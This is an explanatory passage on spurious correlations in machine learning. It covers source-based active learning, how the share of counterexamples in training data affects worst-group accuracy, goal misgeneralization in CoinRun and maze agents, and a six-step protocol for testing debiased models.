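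Active learning is a more common way to choose examples. A program asks a person to label the examples the current model is least certain about, retrains the model and repeats. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows that this fails when the model relies on a spurious correlation, because the model is often confident about the counterexamples it gets wrong.

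Suppose shape contributes 0.5 to the margin and the background contributes 4.5. An indoor cat then has a margin of 5, and a cat in a garden has a margin of −4. The predictions' entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 0.040 nats for the indoor cat and 0.090 for the garden cat. A cat in a glass conservatory might have no clear background cue, which gives a margin of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.66. The program therefore selects the conservatory cat for labeling long before the garden cat.

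Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues address this with metadata, such as the camera, region or hospital an image came from. Their program averages the uncertainty over each source's images and requests labels mainly for images from the source with the highest average. In this example, if one owner's photographs are all counterexamples, their average uncertainty is 0.090, more than twice that of the other owners' photographs, even though no single photograph has high uncertainty.

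They tested this on coloured digits from four sources. One source, with 10% of the images, contained only counterexamples. The table gives the number of labels needed to reach each worst-group accuracy:

| Images to label | 60% accuracy | 70% accuracy | 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the most uncertain source | 67 | 106 | 427 |
| Equal numbers from every source | 257 | 360 | not reached |
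| The most uncertain images | 350 | 736 | not reached |
| Random images | not reached | not reached | not reached |

They also used tissue images from five hospitals. To reach 90% accuracy on the worst hospital, the new method needed 66 labels and equal sampling needed 464. To reach 70%, the new method needed 21 labels and equal sampling needed only 5. The new method's advantage also shrank when the researchers mixed counterexamples and bias-aligned examples within each source.

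The method may not work if training begins with a fully biased set. A model that uses only the background is as confident about a cat in a garden as about a cat indoors, so the source with the counterexamples doesn't stand out. In the benchmarks with a known bias, the images available for labelling also included 1% to 10% counterexamples. No method of choosing images to label can find a cat outdoors if none of the available images shows one.

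### What the first few counterexamples change

The makers can also add counterexamples to the training set itself. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of counterexamples. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Counterexamples in training | Test with real backgrounds | Test with grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| 5% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
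| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |

The counterexamples mainly reduced the background's influence on these pretrained networks. They did little to improve the networks' ability to recognise birds, since the right-hand column hardly changes. In Liang and Zou's photographs of cats and dogs, nearly all the gain came as the share of counterexamples rose from 1% to 6%.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly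 reduced this failure, and larger shares reduced it further. However, 2% can be many levels, because the game generates them automatically.

The same researchers found a slower response in a maze game, where the agent had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. They let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, possibly because the corner was still a good guide to the cheese. But *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that in CoinRun, spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. No fixed percentage works for every task, so developers should add counterexamples in stages and test the model after each one.

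These tests need a baseline, because an agent can reach the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right collected it in 59.1% of the test levels. A program that only moved or jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.5%, so most of the agent's apparent success did not come from pursuing the coin.

### A test protocol

A sound test of a debiased model has six parts:

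1. Keep some counterexamples for the final test, and don't use them for training or for choosing settings. Five labels may identify the better of two models, but they can't measure its accuracy. If a model gets 90% of a group right, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points with 25 photographs, 6 points with 100 and 3 points with 400.

2. Report accuracy for every group, along with the number of examples in it. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so a score of 90% on that group has a margin of error of about 4 points.

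3. Randomise one feature at a time. If accuracy falls when the background varies independently of the animal, the model uses the background. If it doesn't fall, the model may still be using another unintended cue, such as the camera. The makers should therefore also randomise every known cue except the animal, as Teney and colleagues did with their collages.

4. Replace a cue with other realistic values instead of deleting it. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a network may treat a blank space as a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. Include photographs in which the cues conflict, and compare the result with the score of a rule that uses only the unintended cue.

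5. Repeat the training with several random seeds, and report the average and the spread. Joshi and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method and chose the three with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. They then ran each of these with three seeds and reported the best average. When a paper reports the best of many models, it should also give their average and explain how someone could find the best one without test labels.

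6. Disclose all the data used for tuning, including unlabelled target data, group labels, and any test results that influenced the choice of settings, stopping point or model. State how many counterexamples were in each set. A method that never trains on a counterexample may still depend on hundreds of them for tuning.
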